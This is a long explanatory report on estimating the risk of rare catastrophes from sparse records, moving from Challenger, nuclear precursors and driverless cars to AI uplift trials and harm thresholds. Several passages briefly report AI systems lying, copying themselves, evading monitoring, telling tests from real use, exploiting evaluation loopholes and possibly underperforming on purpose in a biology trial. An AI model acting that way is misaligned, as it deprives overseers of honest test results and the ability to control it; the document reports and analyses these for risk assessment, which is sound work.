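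Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, offered a way to get a single estimate instead. His rule of succession starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then gives more weight to the values that make the record more probable. With no disasters in n trials, the average works out as

∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

| Clean trials | Highest rate that fits (5% line) | Laplace's estimate |
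|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 8.3% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003% |

The weak point of Laplace's rule is its starting assumption that the chance of disaster is one half, which is far too high for most machines. Until n is fairly large, the estimate mostly reflects that assumption, so someone who knows how similar machines have performed would do better to start from their record.

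### The shuttle before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The National Research Council, which later audited NASA's safety reviews, counted 24 earlier shuttle flights without the loss of a vehicle. As the table shows, that record alone was consistent with a risk of loss as high as 11.7 percent per flight, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 3.8 percent.

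The physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a given flight in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the official inquiry into the Challenger disaster. He reported that NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000, while the working engineers put it at around 1 in 100.

The Space Shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before Challenger did little to show whether its engineers or its managers had estimated the risk correctly. If the engineers were right that about 1 flight in 100 would be lost, a record that clean had a 79 percent chance of happening. If the managers were right that the figure was 1 in 100,000, the chance was over 99.9 percent. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have favoured the managers' by only 56 to 44 after the 24 flights. By the rule of three, supporting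 the managers' estimate would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years.

The flight history of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's two boosters, was better evidence. A range safety officer had reviewed it and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

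Earlier flights had also shown warning signs. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster's segments, and neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch them. *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that inspectors found the first burned ring after the second flight, in November 1981. As more damage turned up, the two organizations raised the amount they considered acceptable. In late 1982, before any such accident had happened, NASA's official list of critical parts stated that a leak at one of these joints would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Flights continued under a waiver.

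On one earlier shuttle flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment. This reassured NASA officials, who called it a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. He compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next."

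The night before Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern by temperature. The commission that investigated the accident also included the undamaged flights. Joints of the kind that failed had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, but Challenger's joint was at 31°F, far below any temperature in the data.

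The shuttle flew 135 missions in total, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle*, and a second vehicle, Columbia, was lost in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 67. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million.

NASA's analysts later estimated the risk of each shuttle launch using everything they had learned, including from both accidents. They put the risk of the first flight at about 1 in 12, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. Before the 25th flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports no appreciable improvement in safety over the first 25 flights, and large improvements only after accidents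 had exposed the main dangers. The first 24 flights made the shuttle look reliable, but NASA had been lucky. If the risk stayed near 1 in 12, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was about 12 percent.

Casper and colleagues use the Challenger accident to warn against relying on clean records in AI policy, and mention the orbiter's nine successful launches before it. Nine launches without a failure put the ceiling on the failure rate at 28 percent, compared with 11.7 percent for the fleet's 24. The fleet's record is the better one for this accident because the flaw was in a booster design that every shuttle used, but someone worried about a crack in that particular orbiter should count only its nine flights. Deciding which trials to count is much harder for AI.

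### When a few events do most of the harm

So far, this section has treated a disaster as a single event of fixed size. But AI incidents range from a rude chatbot reply to, conceivably, a catastrophe. In many fields where sizes vary that much, the largest events account for most of the total. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed.

A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is worse than x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest event counted and a is an exponent. The lower the exponent, the heavier the tail. With an exponent of 1.1, an event worse than 10x is only about 13 times rarer than one worse than x. The average event is 11 times as bad as the smallest, while the median event is less than twice as bad.

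The worst 1 percent of events cause 0.01^(1 − 1/1.1), or about 66 percent, of all harm. Under an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail, they would cause less than 6 percent.

Suppose a regulator has 50 recorded incidents. The chance that none of them is from the worst 1 percent is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. So more often than not, the regulator's records contain no example of the events that do two-thirds of the damage. In those cases, the average recorded harm will tend to be about a third of the true average. The records may not look wrong, but a ranking of risks based on them would put the most harmful category too low.

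Nobody knows whether harm from AI follows this curve, and the share of harm caused by the worst incidents depends heavily on the exponent. The worst 1 percent account for 22 percent of the harm if the exponent is 1.5, but only 10 percent if it is 2. An analyst could estimate the exponent from the 50 incidents and extrapolate, but that again assumes that big failures have the same causes as small ones.

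### Why AI records are harder to use

The formula (1 − p)^n applies only if p is the same in every trial, the number of trials is known, and the trials are independent. All three conditions are hard to meet for AI systems.

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may have abilities the old one lacked. The old model's record is still some evidence about the new one, much as the history of other rockets was some evidence about the shuttle, but new designs tend to fail more than mature ones. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch vehicles and found that about 28 percent of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7 percent over the long run. Feynman reported that 13 of some 16 serious failures in the shuttle's main engines came in the first half of their running time. An AI developer that releases a much more capable model every year may never get past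 this early period. Even a model that stays the same can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools.

Counting the trials is also hard, because a conversation only counts if the catastrophe could have happened in it. A company might report a billion conversations without a catastrophe, which by the rule of three would put the risk below three in a billion per conversation. But if the catastrophe requires an agent that controls valves and a sensor that sticks, hardly any of those conversations were trials of it. Missed failures also raise the upper bound on the risk. If only a fifth of failures are ever detected, the bound for n trials is about 15/n instead of 3/n.

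Users are also not a random sample. Someone trying to make a weapon will rephrase a request until the model produces an answer. The relevant risk is therefore the chance of failure when someone is deliberately looking for one, and years of ordinary use provide little evidence about that chance.

When many copies of a system run the same software, their failures may not be independent. If forty plants operate for ten years without an accident and their failures are independent, the record contains 400 trials, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.75 percent per plant per year. But if the danger is a flawed update that goes to every plant at once, each update is one trial. With one update a year, the record contains only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26 percent per update. A flawed update would also affect all forty plants.

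### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

No one could find a past human extinction in the historical record, because there would be no one left to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the danger of the worst disasters.

"Anthropic Shadow", a 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, models a catastrophe, such as a supervolcano eruption, that happens in a given period with probability P and that humanity survives with probability Q. Survivors looking back will find the catastrophe in their past with probability PQ/(1 − P + PQ), which is lower than P because no one is left to look back when the catastrophe is fatal. If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, this probability is 1/11, and the true probability is 5.5 times as high. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that for events certain to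 cause extinction "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The model starts from a known P and calculates what survivors would observe. Real survivors have to infer P from what they observe, and their survival is also evidence.

Suppose that after 22 periods the survivors find two eruptions and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving that long is about 79,000 times more likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Ćirković and colleagues stress the opposing effect, that survivors are about 15 times more likely to find two eruptions if the chance is 1 in 2. Together, the two effects favour 1 in 11, the frequency the survivors observed, by about 5,000 to 1. Thomas shows that the effects always cancel in this way, whatever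 the value of Q, the chance that an eruption kills everyone.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. Unlike a human, the Martian could have discovered a fatal eruption, but both have essentially the same facts about how often eruptions happened. Thomas argues that they should therefore reach the same estimate, just as a person flipping a coin would. This argument assumes a view about how to reason when one's own existence depends on the outcome, and Thomas expects it to be controversial.

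The reply seems right for natural hazards, which have a very long record, but it gives little reassurance about AI, whose record is short. Four years without an extinction, roughly the time since ChatGPT came out, give an upper bound of 53 percent on the annual risk of extinction, with or without an anthropic shadow. No sensible person thinks the risk is close to that high, but the reasons for thinking it lower have to come from outside the record.

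### Where records do work: driverless cars

Records are much more useful for road injuries. Crashes are frequent, people report most of the serious ones, and odometers measure exposure in miles driven.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate is no higher takes 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

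Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. The company analyzed those miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). This is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer injury crashes, because average American drivers would injure about 200 people over that distance, and a drop to a few dozen is unlikely to be chance. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because only about three would be expected over that distance at the human rate. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's least demanding test.

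An average over many miles can also hide rare situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which reports no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so freeways probably make up a small part of the 270 million miles, and closed freeways a tiny part.

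The ban is consistent with the company's injury figures, because Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle a closed freeway badly. California acted on near misses, without waiting to find out how often such mistakes are fatal.

### Certifying a failure rate before release

Waymo got its evidence by driving, but a developer that can't safely let its system make mistakes in public could try to run the trials beforehand. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose making this part of regulation. They point out that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe without giving a number for "acceptable" or a way to measure it.

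Levy and Perl's scheme has two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies, such as glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise for a car's emergency braking camera. They insist that this is a political decision, like setting a speed limit, and that engineers can't make it for everyone else.

In the second stage, software tests the system without access to its inner workings. It takes an input that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer on each. If those scores follow a bell curve, the software can estimate how often an altered input would cause an error, even if it has seen few errors or none. It repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the total is below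 the authority's number. An earlier study found the estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answer on small networks where that answer can be calculated.

The developer has to run the test again after every significant update. This addresses fairly well the problem that each new model is a new system, because a machine can repeat the trials, while nobody could repeat 24 shuttle flights.

Very low acceptable failure rates require very large samples. Levy and Perl's braking example borrows aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires more than 2 × 10^18 sampled inputs to reduce it to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence. At a million images a second, that would take over 70,000 years. They acknowledge that the formula is conservative and present the example as a proof of concept. For failure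 rates of one in a thousand, the same calculation requires about 2.3 million inputs, which is practical.

Language models are a poor fit for the method. When testers introduce typing errors into a sentence, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds, although in one check the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or any input outside the agreed conditions. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs that would cause a catastrophe, allowing an unsafe system to pass. A regulator can list most of the conditions for a braking camera in advance, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

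## Anticipated harm: evidence about failures that have not happened

People sometimes have good reason to expect a disaster that has never happened. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) in reply to the complaint that nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes. The paper gives two examples. In 1980, geologists were fairly confident that Mount St. Helens was about to erupt after more than a century of quiet. Months before September 2001, the FBI had intelligence that terrorists were training for attacks with aircraft.

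Mount St. Helens is a better example than the FBI's warnings, which look clear now because everyone knows what followed and nobody keeps a list of the warnings that came to nothing. But the volcano supports less than the group wants, because geologists had a record as well as a theory of how volcanoes work. They had dated the mountain's earlier eruptions, and in the spring of 1980 they were measuring earthquakes under it and a growing bulge on its side. A regulator worried about an unprecedented AI failure has to ask how much of this kind of evidence and theory is available for AI.

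### Accidents that stopped partway

Severe damage to a reactor core is too rare for past accidents to give a reliable estimate of its frequency, but pumps fail and valves stick every year, and American nuclear plants have to report these failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the reports to estimate how close each event came to a core accident.

Its analysts start from an event tree, a diagram that begins with a disturbance, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding the results for all paths that end in core damage gives the total chance of core damage. To assess a real event, analysts set the probability of each failure that happened to 1 and leave the rest at their usual values. The result is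 the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given those failures. If a fault went undetected but no disturbance occurred, they instead calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

In the causal model of the imaginary chlorine plant, the interlock was out for repair one day in 50 and nobody was near the panel one day in 20. On the first bad night, the agent had already sent the wrong command, so a leak needed only those two conditions, a chance of 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. On the second night, the interlock was also out for repair, so a leak needed only an unattended panel, a chance of 1 in 20. Nobody was hurt on either night, but a leak was fifty times as likely on the second. The two nights were also evidence against the model, because it predicts a false reading on a repair day about once in fourteen years and the plant had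 one within weeks.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines a hidden fault as a precursor if it raises the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million, and the same threshold applies to most disturbances. Any event at 1 in 1,000 or more is a "significant" precursor, which the agency reports to Congress.

The NRC's list of significant precursors includes an event on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A false signal closed a valve that fed water to a steam generator. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then opened nine times and stuck open, letting coolant escape. The reactor was at low power, and operators found the problem in time and closed a second valve on the same line. On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there believed it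 had closed. Because an instrument seemed to show plenty of water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the Davis-Besse event a conditional probability of 1 in 1,000. That is low for an event that recurred eighteen months later and ended in a meltdown. The industry may have been unlucky, but operators at Davis-Besse had also temporarily reduced emergency cooling, and an engineer at the manufacturer had warned in memos that others might do the same. An event tree that considers only whether the emergency pumps work or break leaves out the possibility that operators will switch off working pumps.

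Small probabilities like 1 in 1,000 add up over many close calls. The same NRC list has 36 significant precursors from before Three Mile Island. The worst were a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while checking for air leaks with a candle (4 in 10), and the failure of an instrument power supply at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 (3 in 10). The sum of the 36 conditional probabilities is the expected number of core accidents, about 0.96, so someone who added them up in early 1979 would have expected roughly one by then.

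No programme for analysing accident precursors existed before the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison 2004) recounts that an independent review group had asked for such analysis in 1978 and that the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, just after the accident. The first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka 1982), covered 1969 to 1979. It reviewed about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors and put the frequency of severe core damage at about 1 in 430 per reactor per year. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the industry's first full risk model, had estimated about 1 in 20,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, because the precursor estimate includes Three Mile Island. Even so, close calls had indicated a much higher risk than the model did.

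The method has weaknesses. Early calculations were crude and may have overstated some events, while the screening rules of the time missed others. In 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors, along with 53 potentially significant events that they found impractical to analyse or lacked the information for. Sattison also stresses that the programme depends on a law requiring plants to report, resident inspectors who would notice if they didn't, and the industry's detailed models of its own accidents.

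AI has none of these, though it has many candidate events. The Center for AI Policy lists several, including AI systems lying to people, taking control of a server or copying themselves, and calls them about as strong as warning signs will get before a first catastrophe. Its list doesn't separate events in experiments from events in real use, and it omits what else would have had to go wrong for a catastrophe to follow, which is where a precursor analyst would start.

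| Event | What has already failed | What still prevents severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets detailed help with growing a pathogen | The model's refusals and filters | Obtaining materials, laboratory skill, delivery |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | The developer's security | The thieves' skill and computing power, and their targets' defences |
| A model evades its developer's monitoring in real use | The monitoring | Limits on what the model can reach, and staff who can shut it down |
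| An agent sends a dangerous command that an interlock blocks | The agent's judgment | The interlock and the people on site |

Nobody can yet put reliable numbers in the right-hand column. The barriers are less independent than pumps and valves. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may have the same flaw. But even rough estimates would let a regulator rank events and notice when the same last barrier repeatedly prevents harm. That requires reports of events in which nobody was hurt, which current rules mostly do not require.

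### When a test cannot rule a danger out

Developers have already acted on test results alone in the case of biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. One of these models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in what it called a precaution, provisionally declared that the model had crossed a threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

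The main evidence came from *uplift trials*, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by participants who had the internet and Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored about two and a half times as high as plans by those who had only the internet. In a separate series of Anthropic trials with experts, Opus 4 raised the scores of written laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82.

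All of these trials assessed documents, and no participant had to grow anything. A novice with an excellent protocol may still contaminate every flask. The samples were also small. In the expert series, the factor rose to 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just under Anthropic's preset warning line of 2.0. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported these figures without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. The newer model may also have recognized the trial and deliberately underperformed. An earlier controlled exercise at RAND, using the models then available, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

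Anthropic was careful to say only that it could not rule out the danger, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is dangerous. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met its threshold. Acting on the weaker claim makes sense when the response does little harm and is easy to reverse. For example, filters on biology questions annoy some legitimate biologists, but a company can loosen them the following month. The same evidence would be a weak basis for banning a model.

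More testing might not settle the matter, because part of the difficulty is how the threshold is worded. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that its own wording made it hard to be confident whether a model had passed the threshold, and that it would probably revise the wording.

### From test scores to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to convert company thresholds into numbers that an outsider could check. For deliberate misuse, they follow an existing method that starts with a scenario specifying the attacker, target and means of attack. The analyst estimates the yearly harm from that scenario without AI by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The analyst then repeats the estimate with AI, and the difference is the added harm.

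Suppose criminal gangs make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from firms of a certain size, succeed 2 percent of the time and cost each victim $1 million. The baseline harm is $20 million a year. If AI lets them make 1,500 attempts and succeed 3 percent of the time, expected harm is $45 million, of which AI added $25 million. A further multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model. If identity checks and monitoring cut misuse to a tenth of what open public access would allow, the added harm falls to $2.5 million.

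The last ingredient is an indicator, usually a test score, that stands in for the model's ability. Anterola and colleagues want indicators that current models have not already maxed out, that outsiders have replicated and that are directly relevant to the danger. For cyberattacks they choose a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model completed it before 2026. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

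Cybercrime also has a baseline, which one recent estimate places at about $500 billion a year in worldwide damage without AI, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. From that figure, Anterola and colleagues calculate that open public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Nearly three-quarters of the increase comes from phishing, payment fraud and common malware, where defenders also have AI. Excluding those categories leaves about $18 billion.

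The $68 billion figure depends too heavily on the team's own assumptions to serve as a forecast. The team acknowledges that it chose the attack volumes, success rates and release multipliers itself. Its only strong claim is that open public access would add more than $1 billion a year at either end of the baseline range. The calculation still gives about $14 billion at the low end, so the claim would fail only if the team's guesses about AI's contribution were roughly fourteen times too high.

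The trigger they recommend for extra safeguards is a completion rate above zero on the simulated network, with the computing budget fixed in advance. It doesn't depend on the dollar figures. To stop one lucky run from setting it off, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But a single success always meets that condition with the Clopper–Pearson interval they name. One completion in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. Requiring a lower end above 5 percent would fix this, since it would take at least three completions in ten runs.

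The method works much less well for biological weapons. Breach reports and victim surveys can correct a bad estimate of cybercrime, but Anterola and colleagues put the modern rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero. Nobody has observed the chance of completing such an attack either, and the casualties are hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages (planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection) and multiply the chances of getting through each. Existing tests mostly cover planning and parts of enhancement. No agreed AI test covers formulation or delivery, where the consequences are greatest.

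The chance of an attack is the product of the chances of success at each stage, so if AI doubles the chance of getting through planning, it doubles the chance of the whole attack, however hard the later stages are. The absolute increase may still be small while the physical stages stay very hard, and Anterola and colleagues draw some reassurance from this. Help with planning also matters less when planners would usually succeed without AI. If they would succeed 80 percent of the time, perfect assistance raises the chance of the whole attack by only a quarter. Success rates at the physical stages have far more room to rise, and research systems that design gene edits or guide people through laboratory work are starting to help with these stages.

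Some stages of an attack have several possible routes, and an attacker needs only one to work. If three independent routes each have a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 14 percent, so a model that includes only the most obvious route will underestimate the danger.

Anterola and colleagues decline to set a numerical floor for biology because no existing test is hard enough for current models, independently replicated and broad enough to cover the whole chain. They describe a possible future trigger in which experts would estimate the added chance at each stage and a computer would combine their ranges. Safeguards would start if the pessimistic end showed more than a doubling that came from the physical stages. Those expert estimates don't exist yet, and they would be opinions about attacks that have never happened, with nothing to check them against.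 For automated AI research, which has no obvious victim or weapon, the team abandons harm estimates and proposes watching for AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for three months.

### Writing the disaster first

Before analysts can estimate a risk, somebody has to think of the scenario. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this step as the main gap in AI risk analysis. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts tend to treat the first group as if it were the only one, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

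Carpenter and colleagues propose using two teams. One writes detailed disaster scenarios, including what caused each disaster and what might have stopped it. The other consists of insurance underwriters, who estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process repeats. Each round identifies some disasters that had not been imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their mathematical model that the teams should stay independent, presumably because people who have written a vivid disaster scenario are poor judges of its likelihood.

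They take their inspiration from an existing US government exercise. To prepare for terrorism claims, the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the hour and the wind direction. Insurers can do this because they know which buildings and workers they cover there.

The precedent supports only half of the proposal, however, because the Atlanta question is about what the bomb would cost, assuming it explodes. An underwriter asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe would have no claims history and would be guessing much like anyone else. Each added detail also makes a story less probable while often making it more convincing. A single scenario therefore deserves a tiny probability, and a hundred scenarios together still leave out whatever nobody wrote down. Carpenter and colleagues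 acknowledge that their process cannot remove this ignorance, but they expect it to restrain alarm as well as complacency, because a writer who has to spell out how the world ends may find that some of the steps are absurd.

### The dispute over catastrophe probabilities

Many AI researchers state probabilities for failures that have not happened, even without counts, tests or models to base them on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should give these numbers no weight. They start from political legitimacy. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could recognize as reasons even if they disagree, and an expert's number alone is not such a reason.

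Narayanan and Kapoor then consider how a probability can be justified. Car insurers base theirs on past cases, but no class of past events resembles the extinction of humanity by AI, and the estimate depends on whether one compares it to extinct species, earlier technologies or something else. Astronomers use a theory to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from the number of asteroids and the physics of their orbits, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as feeling expressed in numbers when neither past cases nor a theory supports it.

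Some forecasters have good records, and their skill on ordinary questions may carry over to failures without precedent, but common scoring methods barely penalize errors about rare events. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100. Under the Brier score, a common measure based on squared errors, the average penalty for that error is 0.000081 points. The penalty for saying 60 percent when the truth is 50 percent is 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record and still be far off about rare events. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

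Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about the probability estimates, but their first premise is open to challenge. A decision made without a stated probability still implies one. A government that does nothing is acting as though the risk were small enough to ignore, and people who would bear the harm can demand reasons too. The forecasts of economic benefit used to argue against AI rules are often no better founded than the risk estimates. Concern can also rest on evidence other than an extinction estimate, such as a stuck valve at Davis-Besse or a test in which a model helped novices write better weapon plans, which a sceptic can inspect and dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they favour policies that are useful across a wide range of views about the risk.

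Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) come at the problem from the other side in *Probing the Improbable*, which concerns arguments that a catastrophe is extremely *unlikely*. They were thinking of cases like the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If an argument concludes that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, the reader also has to ask how likely it is that the argument is wrong. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound,

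P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a mistake then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, a thousand times the argument's own estimate. The mistake can be in the theory, the model that applies it or the calculation. In 1954, for example, American designers treated one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb as nearly inert, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force.

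Arguments that a disaster is likely need the same correction, but it changes their estimates much less. If an argument gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe but has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 percent if it were wrong, the combined estimate is about 30 percent. When the estimate is tiny, almost any doubt about the argument can raise it many times over. The correction might have been useful to NASA's managers, who put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000.

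The formula cannot show that the risk from AI is high, though. It requires a value for P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the reassuring argument fails, but does not supply one. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full to that value. The formula does rule out treating a very small number, from any source, as settled.

### Which risks have evidence behind them

Bengio and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by sorting AI risks according to the harm observed so far. They write that some risks are already materializing with documented harms, while others are more uncertain but could be severe.

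| Risk | What researchers have documented | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Many real cases | How common and how severe they are |
| Manipulation | AI text can change beliefs as well as human text in experiments, and some real use | Whether it will become widespread |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
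| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far physical barriers still stop people |
| Loss of control | Models tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations | Whether systems will become able to escape human control |
| Jobs | Signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, but no overall effect on employment | How large the effects will be |

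The division is useful because it separates different kinds of claim. Someone skeptical of the biological risk can accept that models give good laboratory instructions and dispute only whether instructions are the bottleneck. The order of the rows does not rank the risks by danger, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. Regulating the risks with the most real cases first would mean starting with scams and leaving loss of control until last, which may or may not be the right order.

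The sorting also depends on when it is done. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Four months later, two models completed a 32-step network attack that no earlier model had completed.

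## Early warnings: asbestos, leaded fuel and CFCs

Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs were each sold for decades before regulators restricted them, and in each case someone had warned of the danger years earlier. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known collection of such histories. *Twelve late lessons*, its summary chapter, reports that the editors asked every author when the first credible warning came, what regulators did or failed to do, what the consequences were, and what later decision-makers could learn. For classifying AI risks, a further question is whether counting past harm would have put these hazards in the right class in time.

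The collection mostly covers hazards that turned out to be real, so it can show how a real hazard escapes control but not how many similar warnings proved unfounded. The agency studied that question separately years later.

### Asbestos: slow deaths that nobody counted

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral that workers can spin into cloth. In 1898, nineteen years after mining began in Canada, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane described the "evil effects" of asbestos after visiting a factory that made hardly any attempt to control the dust. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles, and Deane reported that breathing it in quantity was "injurious, as might have been expected".

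A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, the man said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that the other nine had all died at around thirty. In 1906 Murray described the case to a government inquiry on compensation for industrial diseases and said that factories now took more care over dust. Nobody checked whether the nine had died, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list. The same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

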